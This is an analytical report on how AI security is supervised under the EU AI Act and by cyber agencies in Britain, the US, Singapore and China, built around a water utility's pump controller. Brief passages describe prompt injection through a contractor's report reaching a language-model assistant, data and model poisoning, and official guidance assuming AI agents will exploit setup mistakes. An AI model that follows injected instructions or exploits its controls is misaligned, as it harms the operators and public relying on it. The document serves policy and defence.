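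The German arrangement lets a generalist authority weigh a security flaw against everything else the AI Act requires, but it adds a step. If the BSI suspects that outsiders can alter a pump controller, it has to persuade an authority that may have more urgent cases. The German chambers of commerce thought the structure hard to follow, and their umbrella organisation called parts of the draft opaque (DIHK, 2026). That criticism seems fair, since BaFin, the Länder, the product authorities and a special chamber are all involved. The Bundesnetzagentur's central complaints office helps somewhat, because it has to forward a misdirected complaint and tell the complainant where it has gone.

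### France and the other member states

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, 13 of the 27 had not announced any a week before the deadline, and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted 9 states that had designated both kinds of authority, 12 that had partly done so and 6 that had designated none. Germany was among the 12, and its July law brings the number of complete designations to at least 10. Poland's bill passed the lower house in June.

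France was among the late member states, reportedly because its authorities could not agree on how to divide the work. Its proposal extends the powers of existing market authorities and puts the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate, the DGCCRF, in charge of coordination. ANSSI, the French cyber agency, does not appear in the institute's outline of the plan. It could still lend specialists to the inspectors but would not lead the inspections.

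Of the nine states in the June count, only Italy had made a stand-alone cyber agency its general supervisor. Finland and Cyprus have looser links between AI supervision and cybersecurity. Finland spread the work over many existing authorities, and its contact point, the transport and communications agency Traficom, houses the National Cyber Security Centre. In Cyprus, the Commissioner of Communications holds all the main roles under the AI Act and also heads the Digital Security Authority. Telecoms regulators are a more common choice. Germany, Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia have given them a leading role, and the Czech Republic, Portugal, Romania and Sweden plan to.

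### The models that a national agency cannot inspect

The division between models and systems weakens the Italian design. Much of the case for cybersecurity as a precondition concerns frontier models, and the Italian precondition explicitly covers general-purpose models, but the ACN has no direct power over them. It cannot require a developer to show how it protects its model weights or fine it for protecting them badly. The draft decree left the AI Office's powers intact, and Italian legislators could not have overridden them.

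The ACN has some indirect routes. The European Commission notes that national authorities can propose joint investigations with it. If an inspector cannot finish a case about a high-risk system without information on the model inside it, they can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. Otherwise, the ACN depends on voluntary cooperation. When US restrictions interrupted its talks with Anthropic, for example, the ACN had no right under the AI Act to insist.

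The ACN's powers are strongest for systems like the pump controller, where the model is small, the provider may be local and an intruder could do physical damage. Supervising such systems is useful, but it is very different from supervising the systems that solved AISI's Zero Energy network.

### What a cyber agency brings to the job

The best argument for the ACN is that it already does related work. As Italy's authority under NIS2, the EU directive on network security, it keeps a register of companies that provide essential services, and those companies must report serious cyber incidents to its response team. If the water company reports an intruder in its control network, the people who take the report can immediately ask whether the intruder touched the pump model, and colleagues in the same agency can look up the model in the critical infrastructure register. In Germany, the BSI would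 have to pass that question to the Bundesnetzagentur or a state authority.

Cyber agencies also employ people who can assess access controls, and most consumer protection offices have few such people. This expertise is less useful for most of the requirements for high-risk systems, which concern procedures and paperwork. An expert in network intrusions may not be especially good at judging a bank's data records or whether a job applicant was considered fairly.

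A related argument came up in Germany, where the ministry that drafted the law had two reasons for not choosing the federal data protection commissioner, according to the Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute. The ministry wanted to avoid splitting responsibilities and thought data protection authorities lacked experience in regulating products. The first reason is weaker now because the final law involves so many authorities. The second might apply to a cyber agency that mostly publishes warnings, but less to one that already certifies products.

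### Independence from government

Under Article 70 of the AI Act, national authorities must work independently, impartially and without bias. The Commission doubted early on that Italy's choice of two government agencies, the ACN and AgID, would meet this standard. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025) reports that the Commission's 2024 opinion on the bill called for full functional and operational independence, and cited the Garante as an example of the level required. In a commentary on the June draft for NT+ Diritto, the lawyer Alberto Bozzo wrote that both agencies are closely tied to the Prime Minister's office, while the public administration itself uses AI. He argued that impartiality therefore depends on the inspectors' good will rather than on an institutional guarantee.

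The Italian government does not seem to have published a direct reply, but Parliament kept both agencies in the law it passed a year after the opinion, and the 2026 decree confirmed them. The Commission now lists the ACN as Italy's contact point without the asterisk that marks pending designations. This shows that the Commission accepts the ACN in that role, but it does not necessarily mean that the Commission has withdrawn its objection.

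The objection is serious for public-sector AI but fairly weak for most private products. The ACN has no obvious reason to go easy on a foreign supplier of pump software. It is harder to be confident that it would be as strict when the complaint is against a ministry that uses AI to decide who receives a benefit, particularly if the system is one of the government's flagship projects.

Italy is not unusual in this. Hungary made a government minister its market surveillance authority, and Ireland's contact point in the Commission's list is also a minister. The Weizenbaum-Institut welcomed Germany's choice of the Bundesnetzagentur because it considers the regulator independent. The chamber for police and justice systems, made up of the regulator's president and vice-presidents, may not take instructions from anyone. But German law has weak spots too. For AI in the federal tax administration,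 the Bundesnetzagentur may enforce the Act only with the Finance Ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case and so supervises its own tax offices.

A separate gap concerns the ACN's own use of AI, because Italy's Law 132/2025 exempts the agency's national security work. Such exemptions are common, and the AI Act has one too. But security tools usually have more than one use. If the ACN ran the same intrusion-detection model for national security and for its ordinary civilian duties, the agency would probably be the first to decide which rules applied, and few outsiders could question its decision.

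### Asking for confidences and imposing fines

The ACN already faces the risk that companies will stop confiding in an agency that can fine them, because NIS2 combines incident reporting with penalties. The AI Act adds new grounds for fines. An internal barrier between the response team and the inspectors would help, but it would reduce the advantage of having both in one agency.

In Germany, the BSI does not fine anyone for an insecure AI system, but the KI-MIG obliges it to pass on its suspicions about high-risk systems, so the conflict may remain. The authorities may also exchange trade secrets where this is strictly necessary for their work, and may use what they learn in their own proceedings, subject to the usual limits on evidence. A company's lawyer might therefore advise as much caution with the BSI as with the ACN. A clear rule on what an inspector may do with information that a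 company volunteers while under attack would help more than the choice of agency.

### Fundamental rights

Bozzo also objects that the Italian decree leaves only a residual role for the Garante, which has long protected fundamental rights in Italy where technology affects them. The worry is that a cyber agency will look for intruders and overlook discrimination. This is reasonable because the ACN's general remit includes recruitment and education systems, where the most likely harm is unfair treatment.

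Other bodies can partly make up for this. All 27 member states have designated authorities to protect fundamental rights, including five in Italy and 20 in Germany. These authorities can obtain a provider's documents and ask the market surveillance authority to test a system. The Italian draft also required the market surveillance authorities to coordinate with them. But a rights body that suspects discrimination in a recruitment tool still needs the ACN to order a correction under the AI Act. The arrangement would be easier to trust if the ACN published how many such requests it received and how it responded.

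Some countries have given data protection authorities a larger role. Denmark and Malta made theirs market surveillance authorities alongside a digital agency, and Luxembourg's draft law would make its data protection commission the main one. These authorities know more about rights and presumably less about how attackers break into industrial equipment such as pump controllers. No existing body has all the skills the Act requires, so the quality of supervision depends heavily on whether the lead authority asks for help in the areas it knows least about.

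### Staff and money

The AI Act requires national authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources. Cybersecitalia reports that Andrea Quacivi, the ACN's new director general, told an Italian Senate committee in July 2026 that his agency had received no additional money for its AI work. He explained that implementing decrees have to be budget-neutral and that his predecessors had not seen a need for extra funds. He was relying on a recruitment campaign already under way and on the agency's existing skills, and he considered the agency adequately structured for the task.

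That may be right until the high-risk rules take effect. From December 2027, however, the agency will have to run a register, handle complaints and incident reports, inspect systems in many sectors and help AgID supervise a testing environment for new products. The recruits were presumably meant for its other duties, which are also growing. The draft decree provided for a method of calculating the cost of inspections that find a non-compliant product, so the ACN may be able to recover some money from the companies at fault, but this would not cover inspections that find no problems. In Germany, the government bill before the Bundestag set out the costs of the new tasks for each authority, with separate entries for BaFin and the BSI.

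The AI Office has a similar problem with higher stakes. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of frontier models, evaluate the models, request access to them and seek fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office can also call on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can warn it about dangerous models and advise national authorities on request. Even so, a unit of that size could probably examine only a few models closely at a time, and national agencies have no power to inspect the rest.

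## What cyber agencies outside the EU do about AI security

The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore have no general inspector of AI systems with powers like the ACN's. Their cyber agencies mostly publish advice, and British and American institutes also test frontier models when developers agree. China requires providers of public chatbots and similar services to go through a review before launch. Almost none of the compulsory AI rules in these four countries cover the water company's pump controller, though general cybersecurity law may still apply to it.

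### Thirteen principles from the British government

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary set of requirements for organisations that build or run AI systems. It builds on guidelines that the NCSC published in November 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners. It gives most tasks to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and to system operators, who put it to use. Data custodians, who control the data the system depends on, have some tasks too. A water company that uses an AI system would be a system operator, and also a developer if it adapted a ready-made model itself.

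The 13 principles are ordered by stage of a system's life. Principles 1 to 4 cover design, 5 to 9 cover development, 10 covers deployment, 11 and 12 cover maintenance, and 13 covers the end of the system's life.

1. Train staff to recognise threats to AI, according to their roles.
2. Design the system for security as well as performance, and give it only the permissions on other systems that it needs.
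3. Analyse the threats, including poisoning, and tell operators about any that the developer cannot remove.
4. Keep people responsible for the system, and make its outputs easy for them to assess.
5. List, track and protect the models, data and other assets.
6. Secure the infrastructure, separate development from live use and publish a way to report flaws.
7. Secure the supply chain, and justify in writing the use of any poorly documented model.
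8. Document data, models and prompts, including the origin of public training data.
9. Test every model and system before release.
10. Tell users how the system uses their data and where it may fail.
11. Supply security updates, and plan for cases where no update is possible.
12. Log what the system does and watch for drift or signs of attack.
13. Dispose of data and models securely.

The code is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to follow it must meet the requirements, which are marked "shall". It can skip the recommendations, which are marked "should" and include some of the most useful points. One is that developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. This would deal with the water company's out-of-date test result from March, but a developer could meet every requirement on updates without doing it. Using independent security testers is also only a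 recommendation.

An organisation can ignore the code without breaking any law, and no authority checks whether those that claim to follow it actually do.

### From a code to a European standard

The British government always meant the code to become an international standard, and took it to ETSI, a European standards organisation. In April 2025 ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counts 72 items under the specification's 13 principles, which makes it easier to use as a checklist. In December 2025 ETSI adopted the text as a full European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the principles and much of the British wording. It adds that developers can be "providers" under the AI Act and system operators can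 be "deployers", which helps companies that have to work with both the standard and the Act.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standard. Companies don't have to follow the standard. Estonia's standards body, EVS, adopted it early, and its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists no related EU directive or regulation. Following the standard therefore gives a company no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, which only a harmonised standard can give. The company may still have better evidence to show an inspector than one that follows no standard.

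A certificate would need an agreed method of checking, and ETSI has been working on one, TS 104 216. In early 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described the method as still in development. It also reported that the government would align its code with the new standard, EN 304 223, and encourage companies to adopt it. Until assessors share a method, a supplier's claim that its product meets the standard is only about as reliable as the evidence the supplier is willing to show.

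### How many organisations follow the advice

The best available figures come from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), based on interviews with businesses and charities between August and December 2025. About 31 percent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24 percent had cybersecurity practices to manage the risks, or about 7 percent of all businesses. The share with such practices may be higher among businesses already using AI, since those only considering it have little to protect yet.

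These figures do not measure the effect of the AI code, because a firm may have had its practices before January 2025 or taken them from a supplier. According to the survey's summary, 22 percent of businesses recognised the government's code on software security and 16 percent recognised its code on cyber governance. The summary gives no figure for the AI code, which is more specialised and so unlikely to be much better known.

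Only 1 percent of businesses named the NCSC as a source of cybersecurity information, while 27 percent named outside consultants or IT providers. This suggests that most small firms will learn about the code, if at all, from someone they pay. Only 15 percent of businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, which is a problem because, under the code, operators should question the developers whose models they buy.

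The UK government received 123 responses when it consulted on the code before publication, and 80 percent of respondents supported the plan. Those organisations chose to reply, so the figure may not reflect the views of others. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether the code has prevented any attacks.

Certification has had better uptake, at least for ordinary cybersecurity. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed British certificate for five basic kinds of technical control. According to the same survey, the share of large businesses that hold it rose from 21 to 35 percent in a year, though only 5 percent of all businesses do. Of all businesses, 24 percent say they have controls in all five areas. Some of them presumably overestimate their controls, and others may see no reason to pay for a certificate.

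### Singapore's advice on agents

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) addresses its advice to system owners, whose role is close to that of the British system operators. In October 2024 it published guidelines with security principles for the whole life of an AI system, and a companion guide to practical controls that owners may consider. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) introduces an addendum on AI agents, released in June 2026 after a public consultation.

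The addendum recommends mapping an agent's workflow to find where an attacker could interfere. For the water company's language-model assistant, the map would run from the contractor's report, where an outsider can insert an instruction, through the model to the draft pump schedule. If somebody later connected the assistant to the pumps, the map would show that the same outsider could now reach them. CSA includes worked examples with different degrees of autonomy, such as coding assistants and automated fraud detection.

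This is more specific than most of the British code, but owners are just as free to ignore it. CSA does not appear to have published figures on how many owners follow it.

### How the NCSC and AISI divide the work

In Britain, the NCSC deals mainly with organisations and their networks, while AISI deals mainly with frontier models. Their work overlaps when a model's abilities change the threat to everyone else, and they cooperated on one such case, the Zero Energy test.

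Neither body can order a developer to fix a model, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits AISI with influence across government because its work feeds into regulation and it cooperates with agencies such as the NCSC. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, became AISI's interim director.

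Testing has produced clearer results than the code has. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable all list vulnerabilities that AISI found. Developers can try to fix the flaws they know about. But AISI focuses on a handful of very capable models. It would not test the pump controller's small predictive model, and the NCSC could only offer the water company advice.

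### American testing by agreement

The American counterpart of AISI is part of NIST, the standards institute in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, so the latest name does not mean that the centre tests only future systems.

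In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers take part voluntarily. They often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the tests can take place in classified settings. As of May, the centre also had no permanent legal basis because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would provide one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

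Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press story in Spanish, adds that the centre has no permanent head and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the centre's. On either figure, the United States, which has most of the leading laboratories, spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

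Transformer also observes that the developers' reports that include AISI's findings include none from the American centre. The British testers may be better at finding flaws, the American findings may remain classified, or the developers may have chosen not to publish them. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the centre no longer publishes reports.

### A classified benchmark

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave security agencies a larger role in testing AI models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The benchmark also sets the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks developers of these models for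 up to 30 days of access before they release them to "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies.

The developer can refuse. The law firm Alston & Bird stresses that the order disclaims any power to require licences or clearance for AI models. The practical consequences of refusing are unclear because the details of the voluntary framework are secret. In August, the White House announced that the framework was ready but would not disclose its contents or who had seen them (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

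The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving no qualified outsider able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Adding an assessor would take time and money, but the federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure premises and suitable staff.

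There is good reason to keep some of the benchmark secret, since developers could train a model to do well or badly on published questions, and some questions might help attackers. These reasons hardly apply to the criteria for trusted partners. A water company that wants early access to a model to find flaws in its own network should be able to learn whether it qualifies.

### What Washington can make binding

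American cyber agencies issue voluntary guidance, such as the industrial advice from CISA and its partners. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a more recent example, ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 for organisations that train or test AI agents. The agencies recommend tightly limiting an agent's network access, having a quick way to stop it, and designing controls on the assumption that it will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

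Some developers have made additional promises under an accord with the US administration. On 3 December 2026, officials met six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, mentions no penalty for missing either date.

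The US government has compulsory powers, but they were not designed for judging AI security. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The export controls appear to be the restrictions that interrupted the ACN's talks with Anthropic. Transformer attributes the decision on Mythos and Fable to a struggle for influence among officials and business leaders, in which the centre's tests had little effect. A developer can therefore cooperate fully with the voluntary tests and still be unable to predict whether it will be allowed to release its model.

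Governments can also make security binding through purchasing, since an agency can write requirements into a contract that it could not impose on the whole market. For example, a supplier that sells a model to federal agencies as a cloud service generally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of such services. FedRAMP mainly checks the service around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, and much less whether hidden instructions can mislead the model itself. CAISI could help fill that gap. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions its work on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. Those methods will bind a supplier only if a contract requires them, and a company with no federal customers can ignore them.

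A government can also use its buying power to weaken safeguards. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open in May.

### China's review before release

China's Cybersecurity Law gained its first article on AI when amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure and to strengthening "risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision" (translation by the law firm Haynes Boone). Like the Italian precondition, it states a general aim but gives companies no specific task. When legislators passed the amendment, Caixin Global (2025) noted that China had no single national law on AI and regulated it sector by sector.

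The compulsory review comes from older rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates both cybersecurity and online content, oversees the process. In practice, providers need to complete it before launching a chatbot for the general public. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

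In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document describing what such an assessment involves, which a national standard has since largely replaced. Providers had to check samples of their training data for illegal material, much of it political, and test the model with questions from a prepared bank. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set of ordinary questions.

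The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the assessment focuses more on what a model might say than on who might break into it. A chatbot could pass even if its weights were stored on a poorly protected server. The rules also exempt AI that a company uses only internally, so neither the pump controller nor the assistant that drafts its schedules would need a filing.

Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the maximum fine for critical infrastructure operators, such as water companies, that neglect their general duties under China's Cybersecurity Law rose tenfold to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million). This maximum applies when the consequences are especially grave, such as the loss of a major function. Other network operators now face a maximum of 2 million yuan (about $286,000). A large AI developer could easily afford that, so the threat of losing permission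 to operate is probably a stronger incentive. The law also now covers any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, while the old version covered only harm to critical infrastructure.

### Advice, testing and compulsion compared

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | If a company does nothing | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| British code, ETSI standard | Anyone who builds or runs AI | No penalty | All the requirements, but not who meets them |
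| Singapore's guidelines | Owners of AI systems | No penalty | All the advice, but not who follows it |
| British model testing | Frontier developers that agree | No penalty | Selected findings |
| American model testing | Frontier developers that agree | No formal penalty, though export controls are possible | Almost nothing since June 2026 |
| Chinese filing | Public generative services | No lawful launch | Which services have filed, but not their test results |

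The arrangements that cover the most systems are also the easiest to ignore. Advice can reach water companies, hospitals and individual users at little public expense, but most of them will probably never read it. Testing can find specific flaws in a model, but it is too expensive to cover more than a few developers. China's filing system covers many more services than testing does, but providers do most of the checking themselves and have an incentive to pass their own services.

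Speed matters because the threat is changing quickly. The deadline for adopting the European standard came 28 months after consultation on the British text began in May 2024. Broad principles, such as keeping logs, can still be useful after such a delay, but a list of known attacks would be out of date. An institute that tests each new model before release can react within weeks. Review before release can be just as current, but it makes every provider wait, which is harder on a small company than on a large one with a compliance department.

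The costs to companies are hard to compare because none of the four governments seems to have published what compliance costs a typical company or how many incidents it prevents. The British code lets operators consider a control's cost when deciding whether to adopt it. This is sensible for a small firm with a harmless model, but it leaves the judgement to the organisation that pays for the control, even where a burst water main or contaminated water supply would mostly hurt other people.

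## Turning the legal duty into requirements that can be checked

The five paragraphs of Article 15 of the AI Act require accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems but contain no numbers. Schnitzer and colleagues split the Act's high-risk rules into single obligations and found eight in this article. Six directly address risks specific to AI, one concerns the provider's procedures and one concerns documentation. For the water company's pump controller, somebody has to turn each of the eight into a figure or a yes-or-no question that an inspector can check.

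### Article 15, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites the Commission's explanation that accuracy here means the ability to do the task the system was designed for, which is broader than the statistical meaning. A pump controller that forecasts demand well must therefore also keep tanks full and pressure steady. Schnitzer and colleagues found that the high-risk requirements do not explicitly address drift, so an inspector's best basis for objecting to drift is the word "consistently".

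Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and places no duty on providers. In early 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone was developing these benchmarks and methods. Paragraph 3 is the easiest to check, because providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. An inspector can check whether the instructions give the figure, then test whether the controller reaches it.

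Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. The corroded pressure sensor falls under this paragraph. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" is stricter than "appropriate". Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans, but the paragraph does not require them.

Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. For example, the controller might set the pressure slightly too high one winter. Old pipes then leak more, and the flow meters record more water leaving the tanks. The model is trained on those readings and predicts higher demand, so the controller raises the pressure again.

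Paragraph 5 deals with attackers. Systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, with protection that suits the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against five named problems:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training
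- inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information
- flaws in the model itself

Prompt injection does not appear in the paragraph, but it fits the third item well. Insiders are a harder case, because an engineer with a valid password is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that both robustness and cybersecurity require resilience against disruptions to performance. This helps explain why the same false sensor reading can fall under paragraph 4 when rust causes it and under paragraph 5 when an intruder does. This conclusion fits theft less well, because copying a model does not affect its performance. An inspector would have to rely on the reference to confidentiality attacks instead.

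### The parallel duty for the most capable models

Article 55 imposes a separate security duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that their effects could spread across the EU market or society. These providers must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (quoted in *COMPL-AI Framework*, 2024), a standard no more precise than "appropriate".

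The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary rulebook published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to protecting their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. They must write down a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to keep out. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders without state backing and any other attackers the developer expects, so the developer largely decides whether to include hostile states. The commitment does not apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

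*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the wider process around this commitment. Developers must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They then decide whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model. Independent evaluators contribute to the assessment.

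A written security goal lets the AI Office check whether a developer's protections meet it. The goal can still be too modest, and signing the code does not prove compliance. The recitals of the July 2026 amending regulation state that such codes do not grant a presumption of conformity, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code brings one. To help show compliance, a developer can use a code that the Commission has judged adequate, but the AI Office can still disagree.

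### What a supervisor can enforce in December 2026

No authority can enforce Article 15 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July European Union legislators postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and many national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Who enforces it | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Mostly national authorities | Already enforceable |
| Article 55, security of models with systemic risk | European Commission | August 2026, but August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
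| Article 15, listed uses such as water supply | Mostly national authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, AI in regulated products such as lifts | Mostly national authorities | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 15, older systems meant for public authorities | Mostly national authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Article 15, other older systems | Nobody | Only after a significant change in design |

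An ACN inspector who finds an unprotected pump controller this winter can give advice, or act under network security law if that law covers the company, but cannot order a correction on the ground that the controller fails Article 15.

One new ban already depends on the quality of a system's safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not sell an AI system that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" technical protection. According to the recitals, protection is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents such images or sufficiently reduces their likelihood. Supervisors must therefore assess compliance with this vaguely worded duty a year before they have to assess a pump controller.

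The exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. It depends on when the provider sold the first unit of a given type and model. If a supplier sells a single pump controller in November 2027, it can keep selling that model for years without meeting Article 15, as long as the design stays the same. The amending regulation does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a design change. If retraining doesn't count, a controller could behave quite differently by 2030 and still be exempt. Inspectors should therefore first request proof of the first sale and a record of every change since.

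The Commission can also exempt regulated products from parts of Article 15 where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. For AI in machinery, the Commission instead writes equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Harmonised standards at the end of 2026

The AI Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to use them, but once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the law. An inspector who disagrees then has to show why the system doesn't comply despite meeting the standard.

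Of the standards, prEN 18282, a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems, is the closest to an ACN inspector's work. It was published on 15 May 2026, with public comments due by 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), its entry in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards institute. It covers the attacks named in Article 15 and will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its security goal, according to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. If the final text includes these criteria, inspectors could check much of paragraph 5 with yes-or-no questions. But the draft is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to contain a figure for water pressure. DIN notes that it also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so inspectors will need other criteria for passwords and servers.

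Other drafts were at different stages:

- The standard on quality management, EN 18286, was furthest ahead. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that voting closed on 11 June 2026, but still lists the standard as unpublished and not harmonised.
- The draft on risk management went out for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).
- A draft that covers record-keeping, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), also reached the comment stage during the year.
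- The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still being written in January, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report.

No standard, including ETSI's, therefore appears to give a presumption of compliance with Article 15 yet.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to let a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result at the comment stage. Under this exceptional procedure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee deals with the comments in the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The decision is reasonable when the alternative is having no standard in December 2027, but inspectors should find out what the reviewers objected to.

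### The BSI's criteria catalogues

In 2021 Germany's BSI published AIC4, a catalogue of such criteria for AI services in the cloud. It covers areas including security, robustness, reliability and data quality. An independent auditor checks whether the provider has the controls the catalogue requires and whether they work. This method suits Article 15 well because it ties each broad aim to evidence that an outsider can examine.

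The catalogue gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, however, and it was not written for a controller that runs on a waterworks' own computers. The criteria that the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur have to write under the KI-MIG should be more useful for such systems, but they will guide only German authorities. If the ACN writes different criteria, the same product could pass in Germany and fail in Italy, which harmonised standards are meant to prevent.

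### When the Cyber Resilience Act counts

A provider may already have security evidence from complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. That Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to pump controllers. These duties include selling products without known exploitable flaws, protecting them against unauthorised access and supplying security updates.

A new paragraph in Article 42 of the AI Act explicitly links it to the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling flaws both meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the EU declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. This declaration is the manufacturer's signed statement that a product meets the law.

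An inspector should read the declaration closely, because the recitals limit the shortcut to the requirements the declaration covers. If the supplier of the pump controller has dealt with passwords and updates but not with poisoned training data, the inspector still has to check protection against poisoning. Accuracy and robustness always need a separate check, because the shortcut covers only cybersecurity.

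A water company that builds a controller for its own use generally can't take the shortcut. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to the controller because the company doesn't put it on the market, but the AI Act still treats the company as the provider.

### The choices behind "accurate enough"

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices a provider makes before it can call a system accurate enough. Their example is an app that detects skin cancer, but the same choices arise with pumps.

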